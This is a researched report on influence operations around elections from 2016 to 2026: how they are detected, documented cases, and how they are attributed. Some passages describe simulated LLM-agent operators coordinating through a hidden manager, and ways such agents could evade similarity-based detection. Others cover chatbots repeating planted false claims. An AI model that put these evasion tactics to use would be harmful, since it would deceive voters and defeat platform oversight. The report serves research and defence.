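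The choice of comparison users can also make telling coordinated accounts from ordinary ones too easy. Luceri and colleagues had every tweet the operation accounts had posted since opening, but at most 100 tweets from each ordinary user, all from the period of the operation. Similarity rises with activity, so some of the apparent difference between the groups may come from the longer records of the operation accounts. Silva and colleagues allow for activity, which may be one reason their scores are lower, though they also used a different method and different operations.

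### Recognising operators by their habits

Language models weaken methods that rely on similar wording, but an account's habits may be harder to disguise. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) studied 12,064 Reddit users between 2015 and 2018, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency. They ignored the text and recorded whether each account started a thread, commented on one, replied to someone or waited after a given response from others. The simplest version of their method counts how often an account makes each choice in each situation, and a classifier compares the results.

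Schneider and colleagues scored the methods by macro-F1, which combines precision with the share of cases found and averages the result for trolls and ordinary users. With full histories, the best habit-based method scored 94.9%, against 91.2% for a method that read the text. When the program saw only an account's first three actions, the scores were 91.4% for habits and 74.2% for text. The agency's accounts tended to start with several new threads in quick succession, while newcomers usually start by replying to other people. When the researchers replaced 10% of the actions with random ones to test the effect of errors in the data, the score of the simplest habit-based version fell by only one point.

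The accounts were also more likely than others to post again within a minute (25.2% of the time versus 12.8%) and to go more than three days without posting (4.4% versus 1.3%). Their activity peaked between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC, which Schneider and colleagues see as an attempt to reach Americans early in the day. That is also mid-afternoon in St Petersburg, so ordinary office hours could explain the peak.

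All 99 accounts came from one operator, whose staff may have followed common instructions, so the study doesn't show whether the habits of a Chinese or Iranian operator would stand out as clearly. Eighteen of the 99 already behaved much like ordinary users. An operator who learned of the method could also try to evade it by having new accounts reply a few times before starting a thread.

### Less data for outsiders

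Twitter had released more than 141 datasets on operations from 21 countries, and researchers could use its academic search tool to collect ordinary users for comparison. Cinus and colleagues collected Facebook posts through CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that has since closed, so another team could not collect posts this way for a later election. Silva and colleagues write that most platforms' lack of transparency makes it "extremely difficult" to get data on past and current operations.

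As a result, researchers are testing new methods on accounts from older influence operations. The two 2026 studies rely on Twitter's archive and on a Reddit list of accounts active no later than 2018. The Reddit accounts date from before influence operations used large language models, so they can't show how well a method would detect a network like the one Clemson found in 2024, in which a model wrote each reply individually. Platforms could test this on their own data, but outsiders mostly see only the accounts that platforms choose to disclose.

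### Simulated operators

Because fresh data is scarce, some researchers have built artificial social networks and filled them with AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 users in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. Ten were operators instructed to promote a candidate and spread a new hashtag. The other 40 had profiles drawn from real Twitter users in the 2020 US election, half sympathetic to the campaign's message and half opposed. The researchers ran each setting three times, for 50 rounds each.

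In the first setting, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew which accounts were on their side. In the third, they met privately every five rounds to review their results and propose tactics. A separate agent then turned the most common proposals into a plan. No human gave them a script or told them how to coordinate.

The more the agents knew about one another, the more they replied to each other, reposted the same material and expressed similar views, and the faster the hashtag spread. Agents that knew who their teammates were coordinated almost as much as agents that held meetings. An operator might therefore need to give its agents only a goal and a list of names. In that case, investigators who obtained the instructions would find no plan in them.

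These agents might not be hard to catch. Orlando and colleagues measured their reposting with the same weighted counts and cosine similarity that researchers use on real accounts, and the scores rose as the agents learned more. But the agents had no instructions to hide. They also made up a fifth of the population, far more than operators do on a real platform, so ordinary users' reposts were unlikely to obscure the pattern.

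*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger simulation, with up to 100,000 agents, that shows how operators could divide the work. Ordinary users form the audience, operators act through public accounts, and a manager that never posts sends the operators private guidance. Depending on the phase of the campaign, an operator may post, comment, react, follow or search. Olejnik and colleagues compare each campaign with a matching run without operators to measure how far the simulated audience's views moved. They do not treat the result as an estimate of the effect on real people.

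Agents that divide the work in this way could evade detection by a network built from shared items. Suppose one account posts a story, a second asks a question under it, and a third answers with a link to another site. The accounts have no link, hashtag or repost in common, so their similarity on each measure is 0 and the graph does not connect them. Varying the tone and timing would also evade tests for similar wording and synchronised posts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect groups of AI agents to do both.

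Investigators would then have to examine who replies to whom, which accounts repeatedly appear in the same conversations and how a story moves between them over several weeks. The accounts in Orlando and colleagues' simulation replied to one another, which suggests that some of these traces would remain. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms monitor continuously for unlikely patterns and let outsiders audit the results, but they expect operators to respond by imitating real grassroots movements.

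A looser definition of coordination would flag more real people. A detector sensitive enough to flag AI agents that follow one plan but word their posts differently would probably also flag Georgescu's volunteers in Romania, who edited shared clips before posting them.

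## Elections in which these tactics were documented, 2016 to 2026

The table compares eleven elections by the signals investigators found. Platforms, universities and security firms did most of the investigations, and CORRECTIV, a German investigative newsroom, and the BBC also worked on the 2025 cases. The last column gives each figure as its publisher reported it. Some figures count people and others count views, posts or page likes, so a larger number does not always mean a larger audience.

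| Election | Operation | Signals found | Documented by | Reach reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2016 | Internet Research Agency | Fake local news accounts, hashtags, repeated messages | US prosecutors, two studies for the Senate, Twitter, Facebook | Up to 126 million people on Facebook over two years |
| France, 2017 | Promotion of #MacronLeaks, organisers unclear | Hashtag campaign | DFRLab and an academic study | 47,000 posts in three and a half hours |
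| United States, 2020 | Peace Data | AI faces, invented outlet, profiles advertising it | Facebook, Graphika | 198 likes for the English page |
| United States, 2024 | Storm-1516, Matryoshka | AI-altered video, invented outlets, fake media reports, repeated posts | Clemson University, VIGINUM, US agencies | 5 million views in a day for the Walz video |
| Romania, 2024 | Not established | Hashtags, copied comments, near-duplicate clips | Romanian intelligence, TikTok, VIGINUM | 1.4 billion hashtag views, many of them after the vote |
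| Germany, February 2025 | Storm-1516 | More than 100 invented outlets, staged and AI-made video | CORRECTIV, NewsGuard, Recorded Future | No total |
| Moldova, September 2025 | Storm-1516, Matryoshka, a paid local network | Fake outlets, repeated posts | Alliance4Europe, the BBC | 17 million views for false claims about Maia Sandu |
| Netherlands, October 2025 | Not established | Mass reposting | RTL, Trollrensics, HEIO | 23,000 posts, readers not counted |
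| Tibetan exile community, 2026 | Spamouflage | AI cartoons, hashtags, repeated posts | Graphika, DFRLab | Almost no response outside the network |
| Hungary, April 2026 | Not established | Mass following | Trollrensics | Not measured |
| United States, November 2026 | Storm-1516, Matryoshka | AI-altered celebrities, fake media reports, a hashtag, bot reposts | Graphika, Alethea, Clemson University | 857,000 views in a day for one Talarico video |

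### United States, 2016

In February 2018 a US grand jury indicted 13 Russians, the Internet Research Agency and two related companies. According to the indictment, the agency's staff ran themed pages such as Blacktivist, Secured Borders and Heart of Texas, and bought political advertisements. By September 2016 the monthly budget exceeded $1.25 million, although this also covered work aimed at audiences in Russia and other countries.

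The staff also used the personas to recruit real people. For a rally in Florida, they asked one American to build a cage on a truck and another to dress as Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform. The indictment describes such helpers as unwitting.

On Twitter, the account @TEN_GOP posed as the Tennessee Republican Party and gained more than 100,000 followers. The indictment also lists hashtags the staff used, including #Hillary4Prison and the Trump campaign's slogan, #MAGA.

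In October 2018 Twitter released the posts of 3,841 accounts it had tied to the agency. In *Troll Factories* (2020), a study of largely the same accounts, Linvill and Warren found that the accounts specialised. Some posed as right-wing Americans, others posed as left-wing ones, and a group that Linvill and Warren called hashtag gamers mostly joined in popular word games.

Others posed as local news services, with names such as @ChicagoDailyNew. New Knowledge, a research company that analysed platform data for the Senate intelligence committee, counted 44 of these American-themed accounts, with about 660,000 followers between them. They mostly posted real local stories, so a reader who checked a few would have found nothing wrong. CopyCop's sites later used rewritten news as cover in the same way.

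A team from Oxford University and Graphika wrote the committee's other study. Both studies, published in December 2018, found that the agency had made a particular effort to reach black Americans. New Knowledge counted 187 million reactions to the agency's Instagram posts and 77 million to its Facebook posts, although most of the public debate had been about Facebook. The Oxford team found that the agency's monthly output on Instagram more than doubled in 2017, after the election.

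Facebook estimated that 126 million people may have had at least one of the agency's posts in their news feed between 2015 and 2017. That estimate includes people who scrolled past the posts and people who saw one only after the vote.

Yevgeny Prigozhin, who funded the agency, denied involvement for years. The day before the 2022 midterms, he admitted interfering in American elections and said he would do it again, according to *Trump and His Disinfo Brigade Fall Flat* from the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics.

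### France, 2017

On 5 May 2017, two days before the French presidential run-off, someone put about nine gigabytes of files from Emmanuel Macron's campaign online. French rules required candidates to stop campaigning at midnight. Minutes before the deadline, Macron's team said the leak mixed genuine documents with forgeries.

DFRLab traced the early spread of #MacronLeaks to Jack Posobiec, an American far-right activist, and counted 47,000 posts in the first three and a half hours. *Disinformation and Social Bot Operations in the Run Up to the 2017 French Presidential Election* (2017), by Emilio Ferrara of the University of Southern California, examined 99,378 accounts that had discussed the leak and classified 18,324 of them, about 18%, as bots. Some had supported Trump in 2016, gone quiet and become active again for the French vote, and Ferrara suspected a market in reusable bots. Most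 of the people involved were not French and already had an interest in American far-right politics.

The theft and the hashtag need separate attributions. In April 2025 the French government blamed the attempt to destabilise the election on APT28, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. But Posobiec posted under his own name, and the hashtag's other promoters included people who simply disliked Macron. The use of bots and how fast the hashtag spread do not show that the thieves organised its promotion. Macron won with 66% of the vote. The hashtag was promoted largely in English and during a campaign blackout, so it probably reached few undecided French voters.

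### United States, 2024

Besides the accusation against Tim Walz, Storm-1516 staged several events in the last months of the 2024 campaign. In one, it falsely accused Kamala Harris of running over a girl and driving away. After the vote, DW's *Disinformation's impact on the US election* (2024) included this story among the main falsehoods about Harris.

Another video, from late October, appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Trump. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) lists it among the videos made by Storm-1516. The county's election officials said the video was fake within hours, and a day later the FBI and two other federal agencies attributed it to Russian actors.

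Matryoshka put the names and logos of real organisations on reports they had never made. Shortly before the vote, the FBI disowned videos carrying its branding, including one about supposed arrests for ballot fraud. In *Operation Overload* (2024), the Finnish company CheckFirst found that the operators had also asked more than 800 organisations, mostly newsrooms and fact-checkers, to verify the fakes. This wastes the checkers' time, and a published debunking can introduce the claim to people who had not heard it.

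Russia also paid for access to existing audiences. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged two employees of the broadcaster RT with secretly sending nearly $10 million to an American company that published right-wing influencers' videos. Tools that detect fake accounts or AI images would not have flagged the operation, because the influencers were real people making their own videos.

PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* found that the predicted flood of AI-made misinformation did not arrive, though before the vote many experts had expected AI to be the main problem. *The apocalypse that wasn't*, from Harvard's Ash Center, reaches a similar view of the faked celebrity endorsements and hurricane pictures, and concludes that it is unclear whether Russia's use of AI had much success.

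US intelligence agencies completed a classified review of the 2024 election in 2025. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) cites people familiar with the review, who said that Russia ran the most significant influence effort and wanted Trump to win, while China targeted specific races. The review found no successful interference, which in US usage means attacks on voting systems and vote counts, but it did describe three foreign influence campaigns. *Foreign interference in American elections, explained* (Protect Democracy, 2026) distinguishes interference from influence campaigns, which target voters' opinions.

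### Germany and Moldova, 2025

CORRECTIV exposed Storm-1516's German campaign in January 2025, a month before the federal election. Working with NewsGuard and a volunteer research group, it identified more than 100 of the operation's German-language sites. The campaign falsely claimed that Marcus Faber, who chaired the parliament's defence committee, was a Russian agent and that the army would mobilise 500,000 men.

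Days before the vote, videos appeared to show Leipzig ballot papers that omitted the far-right party AfD and Hamburg election workers shredding votes for it. German security authorities said before polling day that the videos were fake and probably part of the same operation. The story resembled that of the Bucks County video four months earlier, with different names and a different party.

The German government did not formally respond until 12 December 2025, when it summoned the Russian ambassador and said it could now attribute Storm-1516's campaign to Russia. It also accused Russian military intelligence of a 2024 cyberattack on German air traffic control. The January exposure mattered more to voters because it came early enough to help them recognise the sites.

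Several influence operations targeted Moldova's parliamentary election of 28 September 2025 at the same time. Many of the false stories were about the country's pro-European president, Maia Sandu, who was not on the ballot. These claims reportedly drew 17 million views in total, about seven for each of Moldova's 2.4 million people, so many of the views must have been repeats or come from people abroad or fake accounts.

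A BBC reporter went undercover in another network, which offered Moldovans about $170 a month to post pro-Russian material. The network used at least 90 TikTok accounts, some posing as news outlets, and the BBC counted more than 23 million views since January. The reporter personally received the instructions, along with guidance on using ChatGPT to write posts, whereas investigators usually have to infer who is running an account.

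In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disabled accounts that used its AI model Claude to produce material for Russian state media (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*). The users had amplified invented claims about Sandu before the 2025 vote, in which her party kept its majority.

### The US midterms of 2026: what appeared online

Russia's campaign for the November 2026 midterms became public in early September, when AI-altered clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher attacking Democrats appeared on X. According to Political Wire, some clips urged viewers to join a campaign under the hashtag #AllDemocratsAreCriminals. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) reports that Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, attributed the clips to Matryoshka.

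Within about a week in mid-September, the network released two waves of videos on X and Bluesky, some made to look like reports from CNN, the BBC and the New York Times. The videos accused Democratic Senate candidates of corruption or antisemitism, or made claims about gay and transgender rights. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, names targets in Alaska, Georgia, Iowa, Maine, Michigan, New Hampshire, North Carolina, Ohio and Texas. Graphika also attributed these videos to Matryoshka. The choice of states suggests the operators were closely following the contest for Senate control.

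Bots inflated the view counts. Meduza, citing Bloomberg, describes clips that reached up to 200,000 views in their first hour and then stopped gaining views, with almost no likes or reposts. Posts shared by real people usually gain views at a falling rate over hours or days and draw some reactions. At the price NATO StratCom's researchers paid for fake views on X in 2025, 200,000 views would cost about €13. Buyers may hope that a high count will impress readers or lead X's system to recommend the post, or they may be reporting the count to whoever pays them.

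Storm-1516's videos of James Talarico's supposed pupil spread differently. NPR's account makes it possible to follow the first two days:

- On Tuesday 20 October, an account that was about a month old and had few followers posted two videos. Its profile gave a US location, but X had marked it as possibly using a proxy, which can hide where a user is.
- Fifteen accounts that Linvill identified as bots shared the post immediately.
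- About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings put one of the videos in new posts. All three had spread the operation's stories before, and one had advertised for paid partnerships.
- Other accounts then posted those versions as replies to politicians and journalists.
- By late Wednesday X had suspended the original account and one of the three large ones. The other two had deleted their posts.

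Alethea's count of first-day views covers only one of the two videos. Meduza, citing NBC News, reports more than 1.3 million views for a single post. Both figures count views, which can easily be misreported as numbers of people. For example, the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* states that more than 850,000 people watched the video on its first day.

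The same article describes a new way for the story to spread, through AI chatbots. On the morning after the videos appeared, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Google's AI search summaries and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim, and the search summary cited pages that did not mention it. Jessica Brandt, the article's author and a former head of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, blames a "data void", meaning that reliable outlets had not yet published anything about the new claim. She thinks the operators may have benefited by accident. A confident wrong answer from a chatbot may do more harm than the video, because it misleads voters who doubted the video and were trying to check it.

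The companion video against Sherrod Brown in Ohio used the name and photograph of Haya Akbik, a former intern. Akbik told the Associated Press, in a story published by MPR News, that the claims attributed to her were "completely made up". The video damaged Akbik's reputation as well as Brown's, since a false accusation made in someone's name can follow them long after the election.

### China, Iran and domestic advertising

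Russia's effort was the most visible of several. By mid-October X had suspended 13,000 accounts allegedly linked to Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). People familiar with US intelligence told Drozdiak that China was targeting races that mattered for its relations with the United States, while Iran was trying to undermine faith in the electoral system.

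Iran's best-documented campaign placed its stories in real outlets. OpenAI reported in October that Iranian users of ChatGPT had invented seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized publications around the world (Ahmed 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). About a dozen outlets published some of them, according to Drozdiak. Most of the stories concerned the war with Iran and only some touched on US politics, so the campaign was only partly about elections. Peace Data, by contrast, was a fake outlet that had real freelancers writing for it.

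Open campaigning produced far more AI material than anyone has attributed to a foreign state. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, quotes the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. By October the project had identified 220 AI-made campaign adverts worth more than $137 million, up from about $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, and it considers this count almost certainly too low. Many of the adverts did not disclose their use of AI. One showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards celebrating the September 11 attacks.

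### What US officials said before the vote

In classified assessments during the months before the vote, officials concluded that the Kremlin had authorised a new influence campaign, according to NV. They found it less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones and saw no attempt to compromise voting equipment.

On 21 October Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the Senate and House intelligence committees, described a classified report they had just read. They said Russia opposed candidates of either party who had supported Ukraine. Himes told reporters that Russia was "throwing everything out there to generate a sense of chaos and anarchy", and that he had seen no sign of an ability or intention to interfere with voting itself.

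However, the videos researchers found overwhelmingly attacked Democrats. Both observations can be true, because Russia may oppose anyone who backs Ukraine and still expect more from a Republican Congress. But the report is secret, so outsiders cannot check how much evidence it contains about Republican targets, and both men who described it are Democrats.

The government told voters much less than it had in 2024. Matishak notes that agencies issued public statements on foreign threats during that campaign, sometimes more than once a week. In September 2026, officials told Congress that they would write two more classified reports before the vote and release no more declassified information or warnings. Their first report on threats to the midterms, due in May, reached Congress months late.

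The FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published an alert on 16 October, but EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026) describes it as a warning about AI-powered cyberattacks on voters and election officials. CISA did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the Talarico and Brown videos.

By then the Trump administration had closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and Brandt's former centre, arguing that such work curtailed free speech. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026) describes a general retreat from efforts to limit foreign disinformation. DiResta (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, written after X removed a Chinese bot network. She has a personal stake, having helped run the Election Integrity Partnership,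 a research group that conservatives accused of censorship over its work on the 2020 election. Still, a university and private companies publicly attributed the Talarico videos.

### After the vote

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Talarico won in Texas. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026), published nine days later, concluded that neither AI adverts nor foreign meddling had decided the result. Experts told CNA that the real harm may be deeper divisions and lost trust. Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reached the same conclusion about the campaigns' own AI adverts. Talarico was among the most deepfaked candidates of the year. His victory shows that the fakes did not decide the Texas race, but not how many votes he lost because of them.

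Open Measures' *After the Vote* describes mostly domestic rumours, although researchers had expected the operators to turn to fake videos about voting and ballot counting around election day, as they had in 2024. Thousands of accounts speculated that someone had caused real power cuts and machine errors at polling places to keep Republicans from voting. On election night, many of the same accounts called the results statistically implausible.

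These rumours faded after Trump told the New York Times he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. He later shared posts questioning the voting machines, but Open Measures saw no wide revival. The believers trusted Trump, and his one remark did more to quieten the rumours than fact-checks usually do. This also suggests that a foreign network can add little when prominent Americans are already making the same claims.

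The government may not publish an official account for a long time. The classified review of the 2024 election was complete in 2025, but the government had not published a public version by September 2026. Meanwhile, the operations have continued. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview published on 6 December, Linvill said that Storm-1516 had released new stories the week before (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026).

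### What changed over the decade

The Internet Research Agency employed hundreds of people and built up personas over years. The Talarico accusation took a month-old account, 15 bots, a face made or altered with AI and three influencers. Operators now rely less on building their own audience and more on influencers who already have one. This makes suspensions less effective, because the account that X removes is disposable and the influencers can return with another story.

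Influence operations are now exposed much faster than in 2016. Facebook first disclosed the agency's accounts in September 2017, ten months after the election. Federal agencies attributed the Bucks County video in a day, and in 2026 several research groups linked the Talarico videos to Storm-1516 within three days. This is partly because Storm-1516 reuses its plots and amplifiers.

Influence operations have consistently borrowed credibility from news outlets and real people. Brandt gives an example from each presidential campaign: in 2016 Russia placed a false persona's articles on real alternative news sites, in 2020 it hired unsuspecting freelancers, and in 2024 it paid influencers. The fake local news accounts of 2016 and the fake CNN reports of 2026 also borrowed the credibility of news organizations. Operations draw on existing beliefs when choosing subjects, too. Linvill told NPR that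 persuading anyone of anything is hard, but that an operation can reinforce what people already believe.

AI has mostly made existing tactics cheaper. The exception is planting claims that chatbots then repeat to people who ask about them. This had no close equivalent in 2016, though search engines could return propaganda on obscure subjects.

### Why the record leans towards Russia and the West

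Russia has run influence operations in every US federal election since 2016, according to declassified assessments that NV cites, so part of the imbalance in documented cases is real. The rest comes from who investigates and what they look for. Twitter's archive, the data given to the Senate and most of the specialised research firms are American, while VIGINUM and EDMO serve France and the European Union. Staff at these institutions read English, French, German and Russian more often than Amharic or Bengali. The institutions also work mainly on foreign interference, and VIGINUM's mandate excludes domestic operations, such as a party running fake accounts in its own country.

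In December 2022 Meta reviewed the more than 200 covert networks it had removed since 2017 and found that only about a third aimed solely at people in other countries. Russia was the largest source with 34 networks, followed by Iran with 29 and Mexico with 13, though only a tiny share of the published research covers Mexican elections.

The way investigators attribute operations widens the gap. Graphika and Clemson could identify Storm-1516 within days because they had lists of accounts, plots and sites from dozens of earlier stories. Researchers have no such lists for an unstudied network in Nigeria or Peru, so they may find its accounts and still be unable to say who runs them. Unattributed cases are harder to publish and easier to forget, so the next investigator also has no earlier records to use.

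In October 2026 OpenAI described a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to set up a fake think tank and hire unwitting employees, apparently to influence politics in Latin America and damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI found the operation through its own records. Without those records, local journalists and researchers would have had to uncover it, and the places where elections are least studied have the fewest of them.

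## What the traces and leaked files show about operators

Investigators found hundreds of the accounts that boosted Dutch politicians in 2025 and worked out which countries they were in, but nobody can yet say who paid for them. Identifying a network's operator takes different evidence from finding the network. Hackers have obtained files from people inside two Russian operations, so some of what outsiders had inferred about them can now be checked.

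### From a trace to a name

To attribute an operation, investigators judge in turn whether a set of accounts or sites belongs together, whether it matches a known operation, who does the work, and who ordered and paid for it. Shared pictures, servers and posting times help most with the early judgements, but they are poor evidence of who paid because sponsors rarely touch the accounts.

Tracing CopyCop to its operators took about a year. In late 2023 the Clemson researchers linked DCWeekly to John Mark Dougan through an address it had shared with his own sites. The following May, Recorded Future tied the larger CopyCop network to DCWeekly through shared infrastructure. It also found that CopyCop repeated material from InfoRos, a fake news agency very likely run by Unit 54777 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

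None of this showed who was paying. In October 2024 the Washington Post reviewed Russian documents that a European intelligence service had obtained. *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show* (Dissent, 2024), an excerpt of the Post's story on a data-breach news site, reports that a GRU officer had funded Dougan. The Sun Journal, which carried the same story, reports that the officer, Yuri Khoroshenky, had paid money into Dougan's Moscow bank account since April 2022. Khoroshenky worked under cover at the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank.

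Other press reports place Khoroshenky in Unit 29155, which carries out sabotage and political influence operations. Inferring the sponsor from the InfoRos material would have identified the right agency but the wrong unit. The payments left no trace on any website, and most investigations never get documents like these.

### What "high confidence" means

Firms that publish attributions mostly borrow their wording from US intelligence analysts, who distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that a judgement is true. On the analysts' official scale, "likely" means 55% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 95% and "almost certainly" 95% to 99%.

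Confidence describes the evidence behind the judgement:

- **High:** good information from several sources supports it. It may still be wrong.
- **Moderate:** the information is credible and plausible, but too thin or too poorly corroborated for more.
- **Low:** the information is fragmentary, or its sources are doubtful.

Recorded Future (2025) wrote in September that Dougan "very likely" operated the CopyCop sites with support from the Center and the GRU. On the official scale, that means a 5 to 20 percent chance that the judgement was wrong. News reports tend to drop the qualifier and present the judgement as fact.

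Agreement among several firms is also weaker evidence if they all rely on the same trace. If three firms attribute a video to Storm-1516 because the same dozen accounts spread it, they have only one piece of evidence, and all three will be wrong if someone else paid those accounts to post it. This could happen because some of Storm-1516's amplifiers are influencers who take paid work.

### Two attributions that failed

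In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a group based at the German Marshall Fund in Washington, launched a website called Hamilton 68. The site displayed the hashtags and links that were popular among about 600 Twitter accounts that the group said were tied to Russian influence efforts. The group kept the list of accounts secret because it expected Russia to abandon any it named. Journalists repeatedly cited the dashboard as evidence that "Russian bots" were promoting various American political topics.

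Twitter staff reconstructed the list from the dashboard's requests for data and found 644 accounts. Yoel Roth, of the company's trust and safety team, concluded in internal emails that these were neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots. Many seemed to belong to ordinary conservative Americans. Twitter did not say this publicly. The journalist Matt Taibbi published the emails in January 2023 and reported that only 36 of the accounts had been registered in Russia.

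The registration figure is weak evidence by itself, since a competent operator hides where an account comes from. The larger fault was that the group's list mixed accounts it thought Russia controlled with people who amplified Russian themes, knowingly or not. Sharing an operation's views is not a sign of working for it. The group replied that it had never called all the accounts Russian bots and that journalists had misread the dashboard. That is partly fair, but nobody outside the group could correct the misreading while the list was secret. A successor dashboard, launched in 2019, tracks accounts that openly belong to governments and state media.

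Twitter made a different mistake, even though it had private data on the accounts. In October 2018 it released 3,841 accounts that it attributed to the Internet Research Agency. In June 2019 it said that further investigation had linked 228 of them, about one in seventeen, to Venezuela instead, which cut the Russian list to 3,613. For the eight months in between, anyone who studied the archive was counting Venezuelan posts as Russian.

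Twitter corrected the error itself, which it could do only because it had kept investigating after publication. Outside researchers had no detailed account of Twitter's method to check, but they did have the posts, which nobody had for Hamilton 68.

### What the signals suggest about money, staff, skill and access

Without inside evidence, investigators estimate an operator's resources from what the operation produces. Each signal invites a conclusion that may be wrong.

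| Signal | What it seems to suggest | Why that may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated pictures | Little money, no designers | A large agency may use AI because it is quick |
| Hundreds of news sites | A big staff and steady funding | One person can run them with a program |
| Personas with long histories | Patient staff who know the language | The operator may have bought old accounts |
| Identical messages | Little skill, or bought accounts | Staff may have a daily quota of posts to fill |
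| Posting in office hours | Salaried employees | Someone may have scheduled the posts |
| Unpublished documents, or warning of a planned event | Access to an intelligence service | The operator may have forged the documents |

An operation's budget is especially hard to estimate. Registering 300 domains at roughly $10 each costs about $3,000 a year, which a hobbyist could afford, but a government might spend a thousand times as much on staff and advertising and end up with the same 300 sites. Output therefore gives a rough minimum for the budget and almost no information about the maximum.

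Access is the most revealing signal because it is the hardest to buy. Khoroshenky's officers could offer Dougan false stories before anyone else had them, and a man who only republished American news would have no use for actors to stage videos. But public evidence of such access is rare, and an operator who wants to look well connected can fake it.

### The Dougan files

On 10 November 2026 hackers published data from Dougan's devices. Raw Story's *'Now we have the receipts'* (2026), which summarises a column by Justin Ling of the Toronto Star, identifies them as a pro-Ukrainian group calling itself BORSCHT. The newsrooms CORRECTIV and The Insider had seen the material beforehand.

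A hacked archive from one side of a war needs checking, because the hackers could have altered it or added to it. According to *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026), an anonymous source gave CORRECTIV's reporters access to a reconstruction of Dougan's desktop, with chats from several messaging services, emails, documents, photographs and browser data. The source said the data were incomplete. The reporters spot-checked them and compared them with other records where they could, and one person confirmed having sent Dougan an email that appears in the files.

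Ling could make a stronger check because he had exchanged messages with Dougan for years. He found their conversations in the files, hundreds of messages going back more than three years. A forger would have needed access to those messages to reproduce them. The files also agree with the Washington Post's 2024 documents on who paid Dougan and through whom, although nobody has shown that the two sets came from different sources.

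These checks make wholesale forgery very unlikely, but they cannot rule out a few planted items among thousands of genuine ones. Genuine messages can also contain lies. Dougan boasted a great deal, and at one time claimed to be Guccifer 2.0, the persona that released Democratic Party emails in 2016. His statements about his own importance are weaker evidence than receipts or messages in which other people give him instructions.

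**Payments.** Dougan's connection with the Center for Geopolitical Expertise dates from 2021, according to Bernhard. The nationalist ideologue Alexander Dugin had helped found the Center, and Valery Korovin ran it. It was planning a new foundation and wanted Dougan, then getting by as an IT consultant, to look after the website and video streams. Hock reports that in 2022 and 2023 Khoroshenky (also spelled Khoroshevsky) regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for the running of the fake sites.

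Those receipts covered the sites, and Dougan himself seems to have earned little. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) reports that when he applied for a residence permit in July 2022, he had to show a bank balance of 165,000 roubles, just under $2,000. He didn't have enough, so a friend sent him 70,000 roubles to make the statement look right, and Dougan joked that it was a pity he couldn't keep the money. By then Khoroshenky had been paying into his account for three months. Lyndell concludes that Dougan worked for virtually no money. However, visitors in May 2026 stayed at his house, which had six bedrooms, a Russian bath and a home cinema.

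**Software.** The files include a simulation of the program that Dougan wrote to produce and distribute AI-made articles. Ling reports that a single dashboard produced more than 20,000 articles for 45 sites. That is about 440 articles per site, which would take seven months at the two a day that CopyCop's French sites averaged in late 2025. One of Dougan's rules for his AI tools was "Write so it reads like a real person wrote it, not a machine." Raw Story adds that NewsGuard found evidence in the files that he was also trying to manipulate AI chatbots' answers.

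Forty-five sites is far fewer than the 300 or so that Recorded Future counted for 2025, but it is a minimum, because the files are incomplete and registrars had closed many of the sites. The dashboard does settle one of the questions in the table. It shows that hundreds of sites that looked like the output of a large newsroom needed only one programmer, some servers and somebody to supply the few stories that mattered, though the staged videos took more people.

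**Contact with the intelligence services.** Some of the instructions were minor. On 19 May 2022 Khoroshenky asked Dougan to post two links on his Telegram channel, and Dougan did so at once. Both links promoted an old conspiracy theory about American biological laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia, and one led to a channel with fewer than 1,000 subscribers. Dougan also exchanged cryptocurrency for the GRU, according to Lyndell. He kept in contact with the FSB, Russia's security service, and in June 2026 recorded himself singing "Happy Birthday" to his handler there.

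For years he had denied any tie to the Russian state. When the Washington Post's article appeared in 2024, he told his friends how much he loved the photograph and blamed a former British soldier for the leak.

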